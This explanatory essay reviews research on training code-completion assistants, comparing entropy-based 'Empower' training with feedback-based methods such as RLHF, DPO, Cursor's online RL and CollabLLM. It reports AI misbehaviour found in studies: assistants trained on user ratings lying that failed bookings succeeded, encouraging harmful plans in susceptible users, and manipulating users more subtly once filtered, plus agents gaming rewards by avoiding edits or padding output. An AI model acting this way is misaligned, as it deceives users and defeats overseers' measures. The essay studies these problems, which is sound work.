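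The experiments by Ellis and colleagues still relied on some human feedback. The models they started from had already been through their developers' post-training, which for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct included people's preferences between responses. They also chose $\eta = 4$ for the user study because participants in an earlier pilot tended to prefer the assistant with that setting. None of these preferences went into the training examples, but they helped set $\eta$, which is important because it controls how much of the programmer's work the assistant takes over.

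Without feedback, the assistant also gets no direct information about whether a suggestion is correct or welcome. It learns only that some author continued this way and that the estimator gave the continuation a high probability. The estimator provides some protection against unusual mistakes, because it gives them a low probability and the example tends to end before them. But a common mistake may be as predictable as correct code, in which case the assistant learns to make it.

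### The programs and the models

The training programs solve problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems, each with one attempted solution. They started with a public collection of Python submissions, removed repeated problems, and replaced the solutions with new ones written by Gemma-3-27B-it, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. They did not check whether the new solutions passed the problems' tests, so incorrect programs stayed in the data.

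The "human" text in these experiments therefore came from a language model. In the main simulated tests, Gemma also plays the programmer, so the assistant learns what is predictable from the same model it will later help. Ellis and colleagues repeated the tests with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which both wrote the training programs and played the programmer. Using the same model for both roles makes the assistant's task easier than it would be with an unfamiliar programmer. People may name variables differently, leave lines half finished or write the parts of a function in an unusual order, and a threshold that suits Gemma's code could stop completions of theirs in odd places.

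Ellis and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as assistants. All three models are small, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and training them took little compute. Ellis and colleagues held back a fifth of the examples for testing and trained on the rest in a single pass, using one machine with eight graphics processors.

Each assistant, before fine-tuning, served as its own likelihood estimator. The same program could therefore produce different examples for Llama and Qwen if one assigned a line a higher probability than the other did. Every continuation in an assistant's fine-tuning data also already had a fairly high probability under the original model, at least at the strict threshold. Fine-tuning on such text probably teaches the assistant little new code, and mostly teaches it how much of a likely continuation to propose.

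The assistant would not have learned this from its prompt, which tells it to infer what the human wants next, retype the existing code and add a suggested completion, but not to stop at decisions. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the sample answer even makes a decision for the user. The user has typed the start of a function called `whoami` with a parameter called `name`, and the answer adds a second parameter, `age`, which nothing in the existing code calls for.

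To test whether the cut-off rule itself mattered, Ellis and colleagues also fine-tuned assistants on the same programs with continuations of 10 tokens, 20 tokens, or a random length between 1 and 30. The main difference was therefore where the training examples ended.

The estimator sees the code written so far but not the problem statement. This restriction is essential because a model that saw the statement could predict much of the solution, including parts that depend entirely on what the problem requires. If a statement said that duplicates are orders by the same customer on the same day, `customer` would become predictable and the completion in the example would continue past it. A programmer's assistant usually can't see the requirement, which is in the programmer's head. Without the statement, the estimator has to predict what someone would write next from the visible code alone,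 averaging over all the things they might be trying to do.

The existing code can still show much of what the programmer intends. A comment such as "one order per customer per day" would make the field names predictable, and the assistant would be right to write them because the programmer has already stated the rule. Late in a program, the earlier lines often show what the programmer is doing, so the estimator should tend to allow longer continuations there than after a bare function name.

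Contest problems are also an easier setting for this than most programming jobs. The programs are short and self-contained, and language models have seen many problems like them. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real-world code often differs in style and difficulty and may need a more robust estimator. In a company's codebase, for instance, a model might assign a low probability to a routine call to an internal library because it has never seen the library, and end the example there.

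### The conference version and a neighbouring method

Ellis and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the same basic method but presents the data differently. In the first version, the method required only "offline text data", meaning text collected beforehand. The newer version refers to "offline examples of human-written text", and a summary for general readers describes training on text that the assistant "is confident every human would write". The newer wording fits the idea better than it fits the 2025 experiments, in which Gemma and Llama wrote the programs. Ellis and colleagues also removed a headline result with simulated programmers from the abstract but kept the main results with real participants.

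An assistant can also leave a decision to the programmer without stopping. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) presents Adaptive Placeholder Completion, which puts a placeholder at an uncertain point for the user to fill in. For the list of orders, the assistant could write the whole function and leave a blank for the rule about duplicates. The programmer would still choose the rule, but would not have to wait for a second suggestion to get the rest of the code.

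The method also has a different justification. It treats completion as a problem of minimizing the user's effort, and the paper derives an entropy threshold from this, whereas in Empower the developer sets $\eta$. Training combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning based on editing effort. In an A/B test with 1.8 million real user interactions, the method reduced both editing actions and time spent by 31 to 37 per cent, without making the output shorter. That is strong evidence that marking uncertain points can save programmers work at scale. It supports Empower's reasoning about uncertainty, though *From Guessing to Placeholding* bases its case on counting edits and doesn't use empowerment.

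## The case for training assistants on users' feedback

Two programmers working on the same code can want different amounts of help. One would like the assistant to finish the function, while the other prefers a few words at a time. Empower's likelihood estimator uses only the code, so it would end its suggestion at the same point for both. Their reactions to earlier suggestions would distinguish them. In tests described in Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, some customers called a completion model "too aggressive" and others called the same model "not bold enough". Cognition eventually gave users a setting for aggressiveness. GitHub received similarly contradictory requests about Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict changes to existing code as well as new text.

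Reactions also depend on what the user is doing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used data from 21 programmers who had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion. Including these labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting acceptance from 62 to 84 per cent. A commercial product has no such labels, but it does have the user's recent history, and someone who has just rejected thirty suggestions in a row will probably reject the next one.

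People who use a completion tool give feedback as they work, by accepting or rejecting its suggestions. Supporters of empowerment object that judgements are expensive to collect, which is true of paid annotators but not of these users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab, the completion model in the code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day. A company with that much data gains little from Empower's ability to do without feedback, which matters more to developers who have no users yet.

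### Learning from comparisons

In RLHF, annotators usually compare two answers to the same request. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer they prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Suppose one answer to the request about duplicate orders is thirty lines long and identifies duplicates by order number, while another contains only the routine lines and leaves the programmer to decide how to identify duplicates. If 73 per cent of annotators prefer the short answer, the reward model should score it about 1 point higher. When developers train the assistant on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the annotators saw.

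For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ controls how close the assistant stays to that model, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the previous formula. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. If $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the short answer and halved that of the long one, the formula implies that people prefer the short answer 80 per cent of the time.

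Neither method inherently favors long answers. An assistant trained with either can learn to stop at a decision point if the people judging it reward stopping. But annotators usually judge answers to someone else's request. They don't know which orders this programmer considers duplicates, and thirty plausible lines may look more helpful to them than four.

Few users want to compare two answers every time they ask for something. They are more likely to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can learn from single responses marked good or bad, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose it for their experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Developers have since added other sources of training data, such as examples that a model generates from a written specification of good behaviour, but Sharma,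 McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback is still central.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

In a code editor, a suggestion costs the user something even if it is wrong, because they have to read it. Mozannar and colleagues work out when that cost is worth paying. Let $V$ be the time it takes to check a suggestion, $E$ the time to edit it after accepting it, and $W$ the time to write the code by hand. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected time with the suggestion is $V + pE + (1-p)W$. Without it, the expected time is $W$. Ignoring any wait for the suggestion to appear, showing it saves time when

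$$p > \frac{V}{W - E}.$$

If checking takes 5 seconds, editing 10 and writing 30, the assistant should show the suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate the times well, so they concentrated on $p$. They trained models on 168,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers to predict which ones programmers would accept. Looking back over the data, they calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions it showed, and that programmers would have rejected 95 per cent of those.

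A filter like this leaves the language model itself unchanged. Jackson and colleagues wanted Cursor's Tab model to learn when to stay silent. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing no suggestion is therefore better whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. Nobody has to label when the model should stay silent. The model tries different behaviour, users accept or reject its suggestions, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

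This kind of training calculation assumes that the suggestions came from the model being trained, so Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28 per cent higher rate.

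GitHub's next edit suggestions developed in a similar way, but with a different training signal. GitHub added examples in which the right action was to change nothing. It also used reinforcement learning with a grader, a large reasoning model that scores each suggestion against written criteria. The percentages below are changes from the model that each new one replaced. The last column multiplies the two changes, treating both as relative.

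| Model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In the three updates that reduced the number of suggestions, users accepted about as many as before, so the models had mostly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected. This is good evidence that feedback and graders can be used to train models in real products to withhold unwanted suggestions, although these figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

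Empower also teaches an assistant to hold back when it is uncertain, but the uncertainty is about what the user will type, not whether the user will accept a suggestion. Suppose a programmer needs a name for the cleaned list, and ten names are equally likely and equally good. Each has a probability of 0.1, or 3.3 bits, so at the strict threshold an Empower example would end before the name. The programmer would accept any of the ten, so an assistant trained on acceptance would learn to fill one in, even though it couldn't predict which one the programmer would have typed.

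GitHub's experience also raises a doubt about training on finished work, as Empower does. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review. The model was too cautious about editing unfinished code and performed worse than an ordinary language model. According to GitHub, this happened because pull requests show only the final code, without the order of the edits or the attempts that developers abandoned. GitHub got better results from recordings of volunteers at work. The problem may affect Empower less, since predicting edits is a different task from continuing a text, but finished programs still don't record where their authors hesitated.

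### What acceptance leaves out

A tool can raise its acceptance rate without becoming more helpful. Cognition points out that a tool could reach a very high rate by making one obvious suggestion an hour. GitHub's *The road to better completions* admits that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance to choose between suggestions could favour partial completions over complete pieces of code, which they regard as a loss of quality. For empowerment, a partial completion might be just right, but only if it ends where the programmer has a decision to make.

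Rewarding length causes the opposite problem. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning lengthened completions by filling them with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty. Cognition holds the number of predictions constant and tries to increase the total amount of code users accept. This balances the two errors, since a longer suggestion saves more typing but is more likely to contain something the user doesn't want.

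The signal is also crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of accept/reject training that counts pressing Tab as acceptance and anything else, including ten seconds without pressing Tab, as rejection. It therefore records a rejection when a programmer spends more than ten seconds thinking about a good suggestion.

False acceptances are more worrying. In the example of the thirty lines, the programmer presses Tab before noticing that the code uses the wrong rule for duplicates. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model would receive 0.75 for the behaviour that Empower is meant to prevent. Ellis and colleagues' study with programmers can't show whether such cases are common enough to spoil the training, because it didn't include an assistant trained on accepted and rejected suggestions.

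### Rewards that look ahead

One way to deal with false acceptances is to consider their later effects. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) train an assistant on the expected result of the whole conversation. They argue that ordinary RLHF rewards each response separately, which gives the assistant little reason to ask a question now so that it can write a better answer later.

Their multiturn-aware reward scores a response $m$, given the conversation so far $h$ and the user's goal $g$, by averaging over possible continuations $f$:

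$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right].$$

The score $R^*$ for a complete conversation has three parts. The first measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, for instance by running tests on the code. The second subtracts up to 1 point for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The third adds between 0 and 1 point for qualities such as engagement, as judged by a language model.

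Wu and colleagues use simulated users because real people can't continue the same conversation in several ways for every response. They tell GPT-4o-mini to behave like a typical user and give it a goal that the assistant can't see. After each candidate response, they simulate a few more turns and score the resulting conversation. The responses that lead to better conversations become the preferred examples for DPO, or the scores become rewards for reinforcement learning. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

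In one test, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama-3.1-8B model writes it immediately, but also makes it convert everything to lower case and delete common words, which the user didn't request. The trained assistant asks about the details first. A judge who sees only the immediate response prefers the code because it seems more complete. The multiturn-aware reward scores the question higher because the conversation that follows ends with a correct program. This is close to the problem with the duplicate orders, but here the training signal penalizes the wrong assumption.

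The average gains in simulation were modest in absolute terms. On coding problems, 9.3 per cent of the original model's conversations ended with working code, compared with 11.0 per cent when it was prompted to ask questions and 13.0 per cent for the version trained with online DPO. The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions, which would interrupt users in a code editor. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

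Wu and colleagues then tested the assistant with 201 paid participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They first answered a few questions about the topic, so that they started with only a rough idea of what they wanted. Then they exchanged at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They rated the interaction every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

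Documents written with CollabLLM received an average rating of 8.50. About 57 per cent of its users called their document very good, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the original model. Overall satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher, and people finished 10.4 per cent faster. People took longest with the prompted model, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Training a model to judge when to ask therefore seems to work better than instructing it to ask.

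These results make a good case for looking ahead, but they are indirect evidence about feedback from real users. The training used no such feedback and relied on reference solutions that a programmer at work wouldn't have. The participants were writing prose, and they judged their own documents immediately after finishing them, so a document that pleased its author would have scored well even if it failed with its readers.

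### Approval now, regret later

The main objection to training on feedback is that people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 how harmful training on such approval could be. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, and repeatedly fine-tuned it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

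In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans.

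It seems unrealistic that everyone would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also tested cases where only a small share of users were susceptible. Even when that share was 2 per cent, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and for excessive agreement with users hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

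Two remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour in the drug-taking setting barely declined. They also had another language model remove bad conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, instead of lying, the trained model made subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking, which are harder to detect.

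Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour in at least some circumstances, and no real person took part. The experiments therefore show what training can produce when a few users give such ratings, but not how many real users give them or how today's much stronger models would behave.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation disempowers a person if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Unlike the empowerment researchers' definition, this one does not measure disempowerment in bits. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative. The assistant might confirm the suspicion without question, tell the person what to value in a relationship,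 or write an angry message that the person sends unchanged.

A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these effects. They took 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions. In a separate check, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers read only summaries of groups of users' conversations, never the conversations themselves.

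| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the rate in the first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people don't always come back to tell the chatbot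 about their regrets.

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a different sample of over 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, on all three dimensions. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

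This is the most direct evidence that users can approve of responses that are bad for them, but it has limits. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users might also have deliberately chosen to hand over a decision, which Sharma and colleagues accept is not always harmful.

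Training on users' ratings may also do less damage than the bias in those ratings would lead one to expect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, also called a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and checked which responses the model scored highly. Selecting the highest-scoring responses didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the model hadn't picked up the bias in the thumbs-up data but didn't protect against disempowerment either. Sharma and colleagues suggest developing preference models that include empowerment as a training signal, which would combine the two approaches.

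Very little of this concerns coding. The screening removed most technical conversations, and a bad rule for duplicate orders doesn't threaten anyone's values. But a programmer who accepts the thirty lines also falsely believes that the code does what they meant. Their immediate reaction doesn't reveal the mistake, as was also the case for users who adopted false beliefs in conversation.

### Better evidence of what users want

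Supporters of feedback can accept these findings and still argue for improving the signal, for example by using judges who are harder to manipulate. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators. GitHub's grader can penalize a bad suggestion that a busy programmer would accept. But an outside judge doesn't know what the programmer intended, and that knowledge was the main reason for asking users.

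Longer horizons have a similar trade-off. An assistant rewarded at the end of a conversation has more reason to avoid mistakes that the user will discover later, but it also has more time to influence the user. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves, although their attempts with up to ten steps were too unstable to show this. CollabLLM has some protection because part of its reward compares the result with a fixed solution, so persuading the simulated user to want something else doesn't increase that part of the reward.

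Developers can also look at what people do after accepting a suggestion. GitHub now counts accepted and retained characters, the text that users accept and then leave in their code. In October 2025, GitHub reported that this measure had risen by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. If the programmer soon finds the mistake in the thirty lines and deletes them, those lines do not count towards the measure.

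Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe a Copilot feature that learns from what programmers do, without asking whether they approve of its suggestions. The model predicts where in a file the programmer will want to make the next edit. Its first version made suggestions too readily and distracted people even when it was roughly right. Reinforcement learning then rewarded predictions close to where the cursor went next and penalized unnecessary jumps. Programmers using the retrained version wrote more code through the feature and rejected fewer suggestions. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *NES*, trained a similar system on developers' editing histories. Over 20,000 developers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, use it and accept about 43 per cent of its edits.

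Like Empower, these systems learn from what people did and don't need anyone's opinion of the result. They differ in that their record includes the editing process, and Duvvur and colleagues reward good predictions directly, without a rule that assigns predictable work to the assistant and everything else to the user.

Training on users' behaviour can also teach a model the wrong thing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and at one point it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This could look like respect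 for the user's decisions. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

It could do so because the drop was visible in its data. A mistake the user never finds causes no such drop. If the programmer doesn't discover that the clean-up function is deleting the wrong orders, the thirty lines stay in the file and are counted as a success under a measure based on retained text.

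## Does predictable text show where the user's decisions begin?

Empower's training signal doesn't depend on what a programmer does with a suggestion, so mistakes that nobody notices can't distort it. The method instead assumes that a programmer should have little influence over text that a language model can predict, and that the programmer's decisions should begin where prediction fails. In Ellis and colleagues' derivation, the influence of the programmer's next token is the uncertainty about it minus the uncertainty that remains once the later text is known. The derivation drops the subtracted term, which leaves an upper limit on influence. It then replaces the remaining term, an average over possible tokens, with the negative log-likelihood of the one token the programmer actually typed. Each of these steps can go wrong.

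### Where the derivation can fail

Entropy sets only an upper limit on influence, so a nearly certain next token must have little influence, but an uncertain one could have a lot or none. Suppose a programmer types one of four equally likely reminders in a comment and deletes it before finishing. The choice of reminder has 2 bits of entropy, but it has no influence on the finished text, which is the same in all four cases.

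This gap closes in Ellis and colleagues' formal model. The state is the text of the program, and each turn only adds to it, so the token can always be read from the later text. The subtracted term is therefore zero, and influence equals entropy exactly. This is not very satisfying, because every unpredictable token then has influence by definition, including the name of a variable. Choosing among eight equally likely names carries 3 bits. Choosing whether to test for duplicates by customer or by order number carries only 1 bit if both are equally likely. By this measure, the programmer has three times as much influence over the name as over the rule.

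If the later state were instead the list of orders that the finished program returns, the name would carry 0 bits and the rule up to 1 bit, which is much closer to what people mean by a decision. Measuring these values would require running many versions of the program, whereas Empower needs only the text of one.

Estimating entropy from a single observed token can also teach the assistant to make choices on which programmers differ. Suppose 90 per cent of programmers choose one setting and 10 per cent choose another. The entropy is 0.47 bits, which is above the strict threshold of 0.32, so a rule based on the true entropy would end every training example before the setting. But the common setting has a surprise of only 0.15 bits, so nine examples in ten include it and the assistant learns to fill it in. More data doesn't help, because Empower applies the threshold to each example separately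 and never averages the surprises.

An inaccurate estimator is less of a problem for the bound. If its probabilities differ from programmers' real habits, its average surprise is higher than the true entropy, so on average it still gives an upper limit. But this overestimate makes the assistant stop in places where it could have continued.

The derivation also concerns one token, while Empower scores a whole string. Treating the string as one long action mostly fixes this, since the same upper limit applies. However, Empower sets the string's length based on the text, always selecting the longest string whose score stays within a threshold, so the low score is partly a result of that selection.

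Setting the discount factor to zero is the most serious simplification, because it leaves out everything after the current step, including the later choices that the assistant is supposed to help the programmer reach. Empower treats a suggestion that finishes a routine line the same as one that commits the programmer to an awkward data structure if the two are equally predictable.

### A variable name and a rounding rule

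At the strict threshold, the assistant learns to stop before a name even when any name would do. If the function that cleans up the list of orders needs a variable for the keys it has already encountered, the programmer types `seen` or `used`, then waits for another suggestion to supply `= set()`. This wastes a little time. At the looser threshold of 4, a name with a probability of 0.2 accounts for only 2.3 bits, so the assistant learns to pick one itself, which most programmers would probably prefer.

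Suppose the function also calculates each customer's bill. Most Python programmers would write `round(total, 2)`, and the estimator might give the whole expression a probability of 0.9. That equals 0.15 bits, which passes at either threshold. But Python's `round` sends an exact half to the nearest even digit, so 0.125 becomes 0.12, and a company that has to round halves up needs 0.13. The assistant learns to write the default. A programmer at that company can still reject it, but only by noticing a problem in a line that looks ordinary. A default timeout of ten seconds would cause similar trouble with a server that takes fifteen seconds to respond.

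A stricter threshold would help little. A threshold of 0.1 would end the example before the rounding expression was complete, but it would also allow only one token at a time in code where every token has a probability of 0.95.

The rounding problem would remain even if Empower could calculate effective empowerment perfectly. Effective empowerment depends on what people usually do, so a choice that nearly everyone makes the same way adds little to it, even if the choice matters a lot to the few who need something else. The classical definition takes a maximum over possible behaviour, so it would count the choice between two rounding rules that lead to different bills as a full bit of empowerment. Measuring actual habits instead makes it possible to identify boilerplate, but it also makes important defaults look like part of it.

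Ellis and colleagues defend their rough approximation by saying that it works well in practice. That defence is reasonable, and tests with programmers can support or undermine it. But good results wouldn't show that influence was the reason for them. Empower may simply teach an assistant to write what it can predict and stop when its predictions become unreliable. For that to help, the estimator only has to be well calibrated, so that text it rates at 90 per cent turns up about nine times in ten.

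Some evidence supports the modest explanation. *AdaDec* (2025), which presents a method for improving generated code, compared entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, with the correct token's rank among the model's candidates. Across nine open models, five of them specialized for code, the correct token tended to rank lower when entropy was higher. This gives an assistant a good reason to stop writing when entropy is high, whether or not anything important depends on the next word.

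### Forking tokens in mathematical reasoning

The bolder claim is that uncertainty marks choices with large consequences. Most of the evidence comes from models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from a US mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of formulas and fragments of source code. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

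They then tested whether the forks mattered. Making the model's choices less random at forks hurt its scores much more than doing the same elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they trained models by reinforcement learning on whether the final answer was correct, but learned only from the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with ordinary training, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher on two years of the competition. Training on only the other four fifths made performance much worse.

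Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, provide the best evidence that entropy can locate consequential choices. They compared four models trained with reinforcement learning with the three original models they came from. Given the same text so far, each trained model and its original preferred different next tokens at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and the original model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher there than elsewhere. When they replaced the original model's token with the trained model's token at just those positions, the original model became as accurate as the trained one. Inserting random alternatives gave no improvement.

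Akgül and colleagues also tried choosing the positions by entropy alone. They replaced the original model's token with the trained model's whenever the original model's entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, which affected between 1.2 and 8.3 per cent of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another and produced large gains in the remaining two. Entropy was therefore enough to find most of the places where a better choice changed the answer, but the trained model still had to supply that choice. Similarly, in Empower the assistant finds the place to stop and the programmer decides what to write.

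*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) found a similar overlap in arithmetic. The paper tested a model on numbers with more digits than it had seen in training, and identified a few tokens in the model's working where it was unusually uncertain. Whenever the model got one of these tokens wrong, its final answer was wrong too.

However, this doesn't mean that most uncertain tokens are important. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", by grouping phrases of three to five words by meaning and keeping the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens belonged to a planning phrase. Many of the others seemed to be points where the model could word the same step differently.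 The 10 per cent figure is probably too low, because the list of phrases wasn't meant to be complete, but even if the true share were several times higher, using high entropy to find planning phrases would produce many false alarms.

Practical methods have to deal with these false alarms. *TreeAdv* (2026) trains a model by branching its reasoning at high-entropy tokens, but it forbids branching at a hand-made list of tokens, including spaces, brackets and formatting symbols, because high entropy there rarely led to meaningfully different alternatives. Empower has no such list, so it could end a completion because the estimator can't predict whether the programmer will leave a blank line.

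Predictable tokens can also matter. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the popular idea of shortening a model's written reasoning by using entropy to choose which sentences to keep. Across six models, neither high-entropy nor low-entropy sentences were reliably more useful than a random selection. On competition problems, with at least half the text removed, one model kept 78 to 90 per cent of its original accuracy when the remaining sentences were chosen at random, compared with 60 to 89 per cent when they were the high-entropy ones and 40 to 79 per cent when they were the low-entropy ones.

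Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did seem to help in mathematics, but the benefit came from the numbers. Digits are easy to predict because there are only ten of them and the previous line often determines which comes next, yet the answer depends on them. This is only partly like the rounding example, because a digit that follows from an earlier calculation is necessary but isn't a decision. The experiment shows that low-entropy text can be important, but it doesn't show that such text often contains a real choice.

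A more direct way to measure a token's importance is to change it and see how the rest of the answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each point in an answer, they inserted the likely alternative tokens, generated many continuations from each, and compared the final answers. In one of their examples, the model has to name the British head of state, and it names Queen Elizabeth if it writes that the current year is 2021 and King Charles if it writes 2024. But they also found forks, where the choice of token changed the outcome, at punctuation marks, spaces and the choice between "that" and "who".

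This method comes close to measuring influence over results, because it measures how much the outcome depends on the token. A version for code could insert `customer` or `number`, complete the program many times and compare what the programs return. This would take far more computation than reading off a probability, and it would still describe the model's behaviour rather than the programmer's. An extra space may change the model's answer, but it won't change the rule about duplicates for a programmer who knows what the function is for.

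That difference applies to all the research on reasoning. A mathematics problem has an answer that is correct for everyone, and a fork matters because one branch leads away from that answer. But the programmer's decisions, such as whether to identify duplicates by customer or by order number, depend on what the programmer wants. A model may be able to write either version and be uncertain only about which one the programmer wants, or it may confidently predict the wrong one.

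### What uncertainty marks in code

Code is closer to Empower's setting, but the results there are less encouraging. The best support comes from *EARL* (2025), which examined code that describes computer hardware. Over 80 per cent of tokens had an entropy below 0.15, and a small minority were above 0.6. The high-entropy tokens tended to control when or under what condition something happened, while fixed syntax was predictable. However, hardware code contains a lot of fixed syntax, and the paper illustrates the pattern with only two modules.

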